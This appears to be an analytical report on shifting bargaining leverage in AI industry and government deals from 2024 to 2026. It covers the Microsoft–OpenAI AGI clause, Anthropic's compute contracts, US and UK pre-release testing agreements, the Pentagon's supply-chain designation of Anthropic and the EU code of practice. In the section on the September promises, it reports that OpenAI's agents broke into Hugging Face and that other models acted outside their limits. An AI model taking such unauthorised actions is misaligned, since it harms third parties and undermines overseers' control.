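The April terms were still in force in late October 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

### What each company could do without the other

In 2019 OpenAI had little to bargain with besides its research. By January 2025 it needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply, and it had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft could no longer insist on being the only supplier without holding back a company it partly owned.

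OpenAI's revenue was growing too. According to leaked documents cited by Ámbito, Microsoft received a net $866 million in revenue-share payments from OpenAI in the first nine months of 2025. If the rate is 20%, OpenAI earned more than $4.3 billion in those months, since the $866 million is net of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. The October 2025 deal valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, and six months later OpenAI was worth 70% more.

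Microsoft's alternatives also improved. Until October 2025, the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). The October version removed the ban but limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. Three weeks later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services. By June 2026, Microsoft had advanced models of its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) connects them to the freedom Microsoft had gained to compete with OpenAI.

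These changes don't necessarily favour either side. In Nash's formula, an equal rise in both disagreement payoffs doesn't change the shares, but it shrinks the surplus from reaching a deal. Each company then has less to gain from an exclusive partnership, so both may prefer a looser one. We don't know whose alternatives improved more.

Microsoft's business with OpenAI has not shrunk since their partnership loosened. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. The figure combines cloud purchases with the revenue share, and Microsoft doesn't publish the breakdown. Its stake in OpenAI had meanwhile fallen to 24%. Losing OpenAI as a customer would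 therefore hurt Microsoft far more than losing exclusivity.

### How the AGI clause became a weapon

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make that decision too early. According to Fortune (2025), commentators saw the decision as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights.

The definition was open to dispute. The Irish Times quotes it as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune paraphrases it as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, which is an easier test because it excludes physical work and only requires matching humans. A court would have had to decide what counts as "most" work and how to measure it.

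A clause like this gives OpenAI bargaining power even if it never invokes the clause. Suppose Microsoft's remaining rights are worth 100 to Microsoft, and ending them is worth 100 to OpenAI. Suppose also that declaring AGI would lead to a court fight that costs each side 10, and that the declaration has a 40% chance of standing. OpenAI can then expect 40 − 10 = 30 from the fight, and Microsoft 60 − 10 = 50. If they settle and split the 20 saved in legal costs equally, Microsoft gets 60 and OpenAI gets 40, even though OpenAI may not have reached AGI.

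Each new model makes the problem worse. If an impressive release raises OpenAI's chance of success in court from 40% to 50%, another 10 moves from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft's data centres help produce those releases, so its rights become less secure as its compute becomes more useful.

The companies may fail to settle if both are too optimistic about winning. If OpenAI puts its chance of winning at 60% and Microsoft puts OpenAI's chance at 20%, OpenAI expects 50 from a fight and Microsoft expects 70. Only 100 is available, so no settlement can give both companies what they expect from fighting. Such disagreement seems quite likely when the question is whether a machine has matched human beings.

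The independent panel should have removed most of the threat. If the panel had only a 5% chance of upholding a premature declaration, OpenAI would expect to gain 5 and spend 10, so Microsoft could ignore the threat. But the panel could not protect Microsoft if OpenAI really did reach AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights, access to research methods and revenue share would all have ended early, perhaps just as OpenAI's technology became most valuable.

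No public evidence shows that OpenAI threatened to declare AGI during negotiations, but Microsoft could take that possibility into account without an explicit threat.

### What the companies exchanged in April 2026

The immediate cause of the April talks was that OpenAI wanted to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break the Azure contract. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the changes personally over several weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

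The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. One of the products involved was Frontier, which runs AI agents for businesses. The October terms kept API products on Azure but allowed other products on any cloud. An agent service that relies on OpenAI's models could presumably count as either kind of product.

OpenAI had already gone a long way towards leaving Microsoft. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had deals with both Amazon and Google before Microsoft formally allowed it to sell everything on their clouds. Those deals gave OpenAI better alternatives, but Microsoft could try to block them.

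Microsoft had reasons not to sue. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion, so each 1% drop in that value from a lawsuit would have cost Microsoft about $2 billion. The two companies were also co-defendants in Elon Musk's case over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, in which Musk accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI. The trial began on the day they announced the new terms.

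A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." This is a fair summary of the deal. The certainty is about the revenue share, which no longer depends on AGI. OpenAI must now pay it through 2030 however far its technology advances. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products became non-exclusive in April, but under the October version they already ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

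The revenue share has a cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) says The Information put the cap at $38 billion in total, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. The Financial Times' source had thought the cap was probably annual, but OpenAI's own statement also describes a total.

AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts OpenAI's savings from the cap at $97 billion through 2030. By that estimate, OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the cap, which at a 20% share implies revenue of $675 billion, a very optimistic forecast. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its November 2026 rate of $50 billion a year, it would owe about $47 billion without the cap between the April deal and the end of 2030, so the cap would save it about $9 billion.

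By accepting the cap, Microsoft also gave up possible revenue in exchange for certainty. Under the October terms, it would have received its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its share reaches the $38 billion cap once OpenAI's revenue totals $190 billion. On this term alone, Microsoft gains only if the panel would have verified AGI before then. If Microsoft expected rapid growth and no AGI for several years, it accepted a loss on this term.

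Microsoft got some of that back. It stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. As a shareholder, it also benefits from money OpenAI keeps. If OpenAI saved $97 billion and its value rose by the same amount, Microsoft's stake would gain about $24 billion.

### Leverage, hold-up or mutual gain?

OpenAI gained most on exclusivity. It can now use any cloud and sell wherever it likes, where before it was limited to one cloud and had to sell through Microsoft. It also won the right to release some models openly and to exclude its consumer hardware from what it shares with Microsoft. In April it began winding down transfers of its most advanced research methods to Microsoft, except those Microsoft needs for its products.

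Microsoft mostly gained longer rights and more freedom. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now last until 2032 instead of 2030, and it can build AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment also gives Microsoft a large customer for years. Some terms hardly changed, including the reported 20% rate and Azure's position as OpenAI's main cloud.

A shift in leverage toward OpenAI explains well why the exclusivity terms loosened as OpenAI found other suppliers, and why they never tightened again. It explains less well why OpenAI kept giving Microsoft something in return. If Microsoft had simply become the weaker party, it would be odd for it to gain longer-lasting rights and $250 billion in orders.

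Microsoft could also have refused to revise the contract, which already ran through 2030 when the companies changed it in October 2025 and again six months later. A company with a binding contract has no reason to accept worse terms unless it gets something in return or doubts that a court would enforce the contract. Both probably applied here. Enforcement was doubtful because a judge would have struggled to decide what counted as AGI and perhaps what counted as an API product.

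Hold-up over investments already made fits parts of this history. Microsoft had built data centres to serve OpenAI, but OpenAI couldn't easily exploit this because compute was scarce and Microsoft could rent it to others. OpenAI may have been more exposed. It wanted Microsoft's support for its restructuring in 2025, and by April 2026 it needed Microsoft's permission to carry out deals it had already signed. Microsoft could ask for something in return both times. That would be hold-up by Microsoft, although OpenAI had agreed to the restrictions years earlier and knew about them when it signed with Amazon.

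The best explanation for dropping the AGI clause is that both companies gained from it. Their incentives are better evidence of this than their public praise for the new terms as more predictable, since companies rarely admit to losing a negotiation. Dropping the clause removed the risk of an expensive dispute over a vague definition, and Microsoft no longer had to fear that its own compute would help to end its rights. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could value it more easily with a fixed limit on what it owed Microsoft.

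Letting OpenAI sell through other clouds may also have increased the total. Microsoft receives its 20% even when a customer buys through Amazon or Google. If OpenAI's sales were 100 under exclusivity and 150 with wider distribution, Microsoft would receive 30 instead of 20. Its gain would be limited because it would lose some Azure business and, once payments reached the cap, would benefit only as a shareholder.

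The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The same events that strengthened OpenAI also made exclusivity more wasteful, because a company that outgrows its supplier loses more sales by staying with it. The companies had rewritten the agreement only six months before the April deal, and they reopened it when a specific sale to Amazon made an ambiguous term expensive. It seems clear that a gradual change in leverage had little to do with the deal's timing.

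### Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it bought compute from several rival suppliers as it grew. Its revenue has also risen faster than OpenAI's, so if growth alone determined terms, its suppliers would have had to offer steadily better ones.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists several of its deals beside its annualized revenue at the time. The table adds the minimum commitments in an amended share prospectus, from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*:

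| Date | Agreement | Anthropic's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure services, with investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia | About $9 billion at the end of the year |
| 6 April 2026 | Google's AI chips, in a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, at no published price | Over $30 billion |
| 20 April 2026 | More than $100 billion of Amazon cloud services over ten years, with $5 billion invested at once and up to $20 billion later | Over $30 billion |
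| November 2026 filing | Minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft | $81 billion at the end of October |

Anthropic's obligations grew along with its leverage, probably because its need for chips grew too. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean notes that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so in April 2026 it was negotiating for capacity it would need in 2027. In the Amazon deal, it secured up to five gigawatts of capacity and the option to buy future generations of Amazon's chips.

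A large commitment can still be a good deal for a growing company. Spread evenly over ten years, the $110 billion minimum with Amazon comes to $11 billion a year. That was about 37% of Anthropic's annualized revenue when the company signed, but only 14% by the end of October. By fixing the dollar amount early, Anthropic kept the benefit of its later growth.

Anthropic's total contract commitments are much larger. Of its $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is 87% of its annualized revenue at the end of October. If growth stopped, Anthropic would have to renegotiate from a very weak position.

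The price of Anthropic's shares may be better evidence of leverage. Amazon bought its $5 billion stake in April at a valuation of $350 billion, while other investors were offering over $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At the higher valuation, Amazon's shares would have been worth about $11.4 billion. The $6.4 billion difference looks like a payment from Anthropic to a supplier it couldn't do without.

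A more ordinary explanation is that Amazon may only have been slow to update its price. It paid the same price as the investors who put in $30 billion in February, at a valuation of $350 billion before their money was added and $380 billion after. Even so, Anthropic accepted that price when it had offers at more than twice the valuation.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, got no such discount later in the year. Mint reports that Alphabet could buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing, at the same price as the public. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The difference in terms is consistent with Anthropic having gained leverage, but doesn't prove it, because the two investments differ in too many other ways.

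Shares also help a developer that can't afford to pay cash for the compute that will give it leverage, because it can pay with part of its future value. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that notes like these become more valuable as Anthropic does. This increase was the main reason for a $72.4 billion accounting charge in the first half of 2026.

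Amazon gets money from this arrangement but little control. Its stake can't exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic therefore doesn't need any single partner's permission to buy from a rival, whereas OpenAI's need for such permission made its growth so contentious.

### Cursor and the arrival of a rival owner

A company's leverage can also change suddenly when another company buys it. Cursor, a coding tool, relied partly on OpenAI's models when SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, so OpenAI was now supplying a direct competitor. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed to cut off access on 12 November.

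OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. The concern is understandable, because a rival may use a model's answers to train its own model. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to weaken a competitor's product, and Musk, who controls SpaceX, had been suing OpenAI.

OpenAI extended the access beyond November and never cut it off. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained wider access to the more capable Astra family. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

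This outcome fits OpenAI's stated concern better than it fits a plan to hurt a rival, which would hardly have included expanding access. The threat to leave may still have helped OpenAI get the protections. Grok Build also offers other companies' models, so losing OpenAI's would have damaged the product without destroying it. Neither side disclosed the financial terms, and SpaceX may also have paid more.

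## Testing, access and use agreements with governments, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft could have sued if OpenAI had broken their contract, but a government can't enforce a voluntary testing agreement that way. The terms of a voluntary agreement should therefore follow the balance of power more closely, because either side can ask for better ones when its position improves. The published terms of the US testing agreements moved in the government's favour, even though AI developers grew enormously between 2024 and 2026.

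### Did it pay to sign early?

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024, about six months after its formal launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding, which have no legal force. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on the feedback it gave the two companies. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June.

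Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements. NIST, the centre's parent agency, set out the newer terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

| | Announced in August 2024 | Announced in May 2026 |
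|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with the earlier two renegotiated |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Safeguards | No published term | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified testing | No published term | The agreements support it |
| Who takes part | The institute, with British collaboration on feedback | CAISI and evaluators from across the government |
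| Main purpose | Finding and reducing safety risks | Assessing national security risks and international competition |

The change may be smaller than it looks. NIST says developers often remove safeguards, but they may not be obliged to. The 2024 agreements may also have allowed classified testing, even though nobody announced it. The government did not announce in either year how many weeks before release it gets a model, who settles a disputed finding, or whether it can ask for a delay.

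No published term sets the early signers apart from the late ones. OpenAI and Anthropic may have kept some private concession, but the renegotiation suggests that signing early protected them very little. They accepted changes that reflected directives from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan, which appeared almost a year after they first signed. They probably did keep the benefit of experience, since they had worked with the government's testers for 20 months before the others signed.

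As far as outsiders can tell, the late signers faced no penalty for waiting, which is to be expected when promises aren't binding.

The government announced the same general terms for companies in very different positions. Google has its own chips and large profits from other businesses, while Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon. If leverage had decided each company's terms, the terms should have differed more. The government may have used a standard agreement, or the public summary may be too general to show the differences.

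The change of administration is the best-documented cause of the new terms, since NIST attributes the renegotiation to the new administration's directives. More capable models probably mattered too, because a government has more reason to test a model on a classified network if the model might be able to attack one. Both changes happened over the same 20 months, so we can't determine from the agreements alone how much each contributed.

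### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, made the second cause much more urgent. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would give the model to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tom's Hardware reported that in May the White House was considering compulsory reviews because of Mythos.

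President Trump chose a voluntary system instead. He called off the signing of an initial executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. In June he signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That time could help the government catch up with what a developer knows about its model, but since 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered only a week would presumably still be taking part.

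The White House finished the detailed framework by the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen it before officials briefed them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This looks like a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives the government leverage only if refusing would hurt the companies. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part, so a developer that quietly declined might lose some goodwill in Washington but very little public reputation.

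That may be why Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. A government that wants voluntary cooperation can't ask companies for much more than they already give, unless it offers them something new or gives them more to lose by refusing.

Secrecy also prevents companies that negotiate later from seeing what their rivals accepted, so they can't use those terms as a reference point or tell whether the government is asking more of them. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might find it hard to decide whether to join.

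At least one developer took part. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". OpenAI may have wanted the government's advice or to avoid compulsory rules, and either motive would make sense even for a developer in a strong position.

### What happened to the September promises

The largest change in access came after a series of incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other cases of models acting outside their limits then became public. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

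Later that month, Trump agreed to a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Only four months separate these promises from the May testing agreements. The incidents explain such a quick change better than a gradual shift in leverage does, particularly since the developers' models were improving throughout. The incidents gave the public and the government a reason to doubt the developers' own assurances, and made it riskier for a developer to offer nothing. In terms of Nash's formula, they lowered the developers' disagreement payoffs.

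By November, OpenAI had turned its promise into narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz describes a team of six from Apollo that will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

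METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, mainly to benefit OpenAI's staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI justified these agreements by citing the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as an apparent retreat from the stronger promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more. OpenAI announced the agreements in the same week that California sued it, with the state's attorney general calling the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", so a drop in public pressure since September doesn't explain the weaker offer very well. A simpler possibility is that Altman made a broad promise in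 a day, and OpenAI's staff and lawyers then had two months to work out what keeping it would involve.

The accord followed a similar course, with general commitments first and dates later. Officials met the signers on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed:

| Date | What the companies are due to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
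| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce internal controls, including controls on unexpected access to outside systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Signing before settling the details let the White House get an agreement while the incidents were recent. But it also let the companies negotiate the demanding parts later, and they will choose and pay the auditors. An auditor that depends on a company for its fee and access has little leverage over that company, even if the original promise was sincere.

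The government has sometimes used firmer language. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

### A testing centre in a weaker position

The government's testing centre was losing staff while the developers were promising more access. In November an Associated Press investigation, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

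The centre's leadership had changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job four days after starting, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

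The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. This matters for bargaining because a developer cooperates partly for the testers' advice and endorsement, and gets less from the deal if the testers leave and the reports stop. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it valued a competent government tester, or at least preferred one to other forms of oversight.

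The developers also face a risk they couldn't have accounted for when they first signed. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with a technical institute, but two years later the same cooperation could expose their results to officials with quite different interests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has led the Pentagon's public criticism of Anthropic. He is also one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies. A developer may reasonably share less with evaluators if it can't predict who will eventually use the information.

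### How Washington interrupted Britain's access

The British AI Security Institute had no legal power to demand unreleased American models and relied on long-standing voluntary arrangements with developers. In September 2026 the US government, which was not a party to those arrangements, easily interrupted them.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute early access. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had not evaluated before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg,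 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also called this the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute did test OpenAI's Astra before its release, but OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review as well. Washington therefore seems to have been asking to test first, not exclusively.

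Which government tests a model first can still make a large difference to an agreement. If American officials take most of the 30 days before a release, Britain's institute may get the model too late for its findings to affect the safeguards. Its agreement would then be much less useful, even though it remained in place.

Suppose, for example, that early testing is worth 10 to a developer, which gets expert advice, and 10 to Britain. If Washington disapproves and the developer loses goodwill worth 15, cooperating leaves the developer 5 worse off. The deal would still create 5 in total, so Britain could save it by offering the developer something worth between 5 and 10, but a testing institute has few ways to compensate a company. If the lost goodwill were worth 25, the developer would need at least 15 in compensation, which is more than Britain would be willing to offer.

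In this example, the agreement collapsed for a reason outside the two parties. Britain's expertise was just as good as before, and the developer valued it just as much.

The US government reversed its position in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, says this followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Britain therefore recovered its access by negotiating with the US government, which wasn't a party to the testing arrangements. LBC also says Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request. That may be right, but Anthropic itself said it had limited the model to US organisations, and Business Standard reports that the US government had earlier stopped the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

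The episode lasted about six weeks, too short for the relative strength of Britain and the developers to have changed much. The terms depended on a policy decision in Washington, and another decision could change them again.

### How the Pentagon reopened its deal with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic arose after they signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military then used Claude in classified systems, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

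In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to remove the limits.

The parties disagree about how much the limits cover. Anthropic said it was concerned about fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Michael has described the restrictions more broadly, saying they rule out battlefield management and weapons development. By his account, the Pentagon was asking for access to ordinary military uses, while by Anthropic's it was asking for two exceptional ones.

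Each side had some leverage when the talks failed. The Pentagon had come to rely on Claude, and it kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That reliance should have weakened the Pentagon's position, by the logic of the obsolescing bargain.

Losing the contract wasn't much of a threat to Anthropic either. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, the payment would have equalled about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse if its revenue had still been at its 2024 level.

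The Pentagon could do more than cancel the contract. On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed the department to bar its other contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, so a disagreement over one contract affected Anthropic's business with many other companies. Anthropic claims it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, though no court has settled on a figure.

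Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To retaliate against Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
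| Result | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation stands |

The appeals court found that FASCSA is broader than the other law and doesn't require a supplier to have hostile intentions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It did not reject the California court's reading of the other law. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedures FASCSA requires before a designation, calling it harmless error.

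The evidence before the court included Claude's refusal to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court considered that fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the model after deployment, and that Anthropic had already resolved the earlier refusals. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required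 malicious intent.

The ruling could affect negotiations that don't involve Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that agencies might use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Suppose a developer would lose $3 billion from a designation that survived in court, and values its restrictions at $2 billion. If it thinks a designation has a 50% chance of surviving, refusing the government's demand has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, so it refuses. If a ruling like this one raises the chance to 80%, the expected cost rises to $2.4 billion and the developer accepts the demand, even if its models and revenue are the same.

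On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

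The designation remains in force. Michael said on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war or supply-chain activities. Investors had bought those shares knowing about the dispute. So the government could harm Anthropic, but apparently not enough to make it accept the terms.

In May 2026 Anthropic had a newly renegotiated testing agreement with the Commerce Department while it was suing the Defense Department. Both relationships involved the same model family, and the departments' different aims explain the contrast better than timing does. Commerce wanted to learn what Claude could do, which Anthropic was happy to show, whereas the Defense Department wanted control over how it used the model.

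### Signing Europe's code before enforcement began

The European Union gave developers a clearer deadline. Its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Three weeks before the duties began, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies could sign to help show that they complied.

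The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. It requires signers to assess severe risks, report serious incidents, give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. These terms overlap with the American testing agreements, but they are backed by a law with penalties.

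Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

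Signing early brought one advantage, which was temporary leniency. The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signers that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them instead of treating them as having broken the code. A company that signed in August 2026 would get the same text without that leniency. The time to influence the permanent terms was during the drafting, when the developers and about a thousand other participants could comment.

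Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign. It could choose how to comply, but risked more questions from the AI Office about whether its methods were good enough. Any developer can gain only so much by holding out in Europe, because it keeps its legal duties and loses only a convenient way of meeting them. Under the American agreements, by contrast, a developer that refuses to sign has no testing obligations under the agreement.

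Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. The maximum fine therefore grows with the company, unlike a fixed penalty or a $200 million contract. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

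European legislators set these dates in 2024, before anyone knew which developers would be leading when enforcement began, so the dates don't reflect a change in the companies' bargaining position. The law may still have affected when companies signed, since a code becomes more attractive as the duties behind it approach. But OpenAI signed the code and Meta, which faced the same dates, did not. Fourteen months later Meta signed the White House accord, which has no comparable fines. Meta's two decisions are easier to explain by what it could be forced to do under each document than by any growth in its leverage.

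## Contract terms that allow for shifts in leverage

Terms that suit both sides in year one can give one of them a reason to leave in year two. In the example where the developer got 30 of the 100 and the government got 70, the developer would have had only 10 without a deal. By year two, it would get 50 without one. If they had fixed their shares permanently and no court could enforce them, the developer would leave in year two, and the government's payoff would fall from 70 to 10.

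In year two, the government would have accepted a developer share as high as 90 to keep the developer in the deal. Any share from 50 to 90 would have kept both sides in, compared with 10 to 50 in year one. A fixed share of 50 is the only one that works in both years, and it would fail if the developer's disagreement payoff rose even slightly further.

Several kinds of terms can help, and each addresses a different problem:

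| Term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Short duration | Fixed terms go out of date as leverage shifts |
| Scheduled renegotiation | The parties want a long relationship but can't tell which terms will suit them later |
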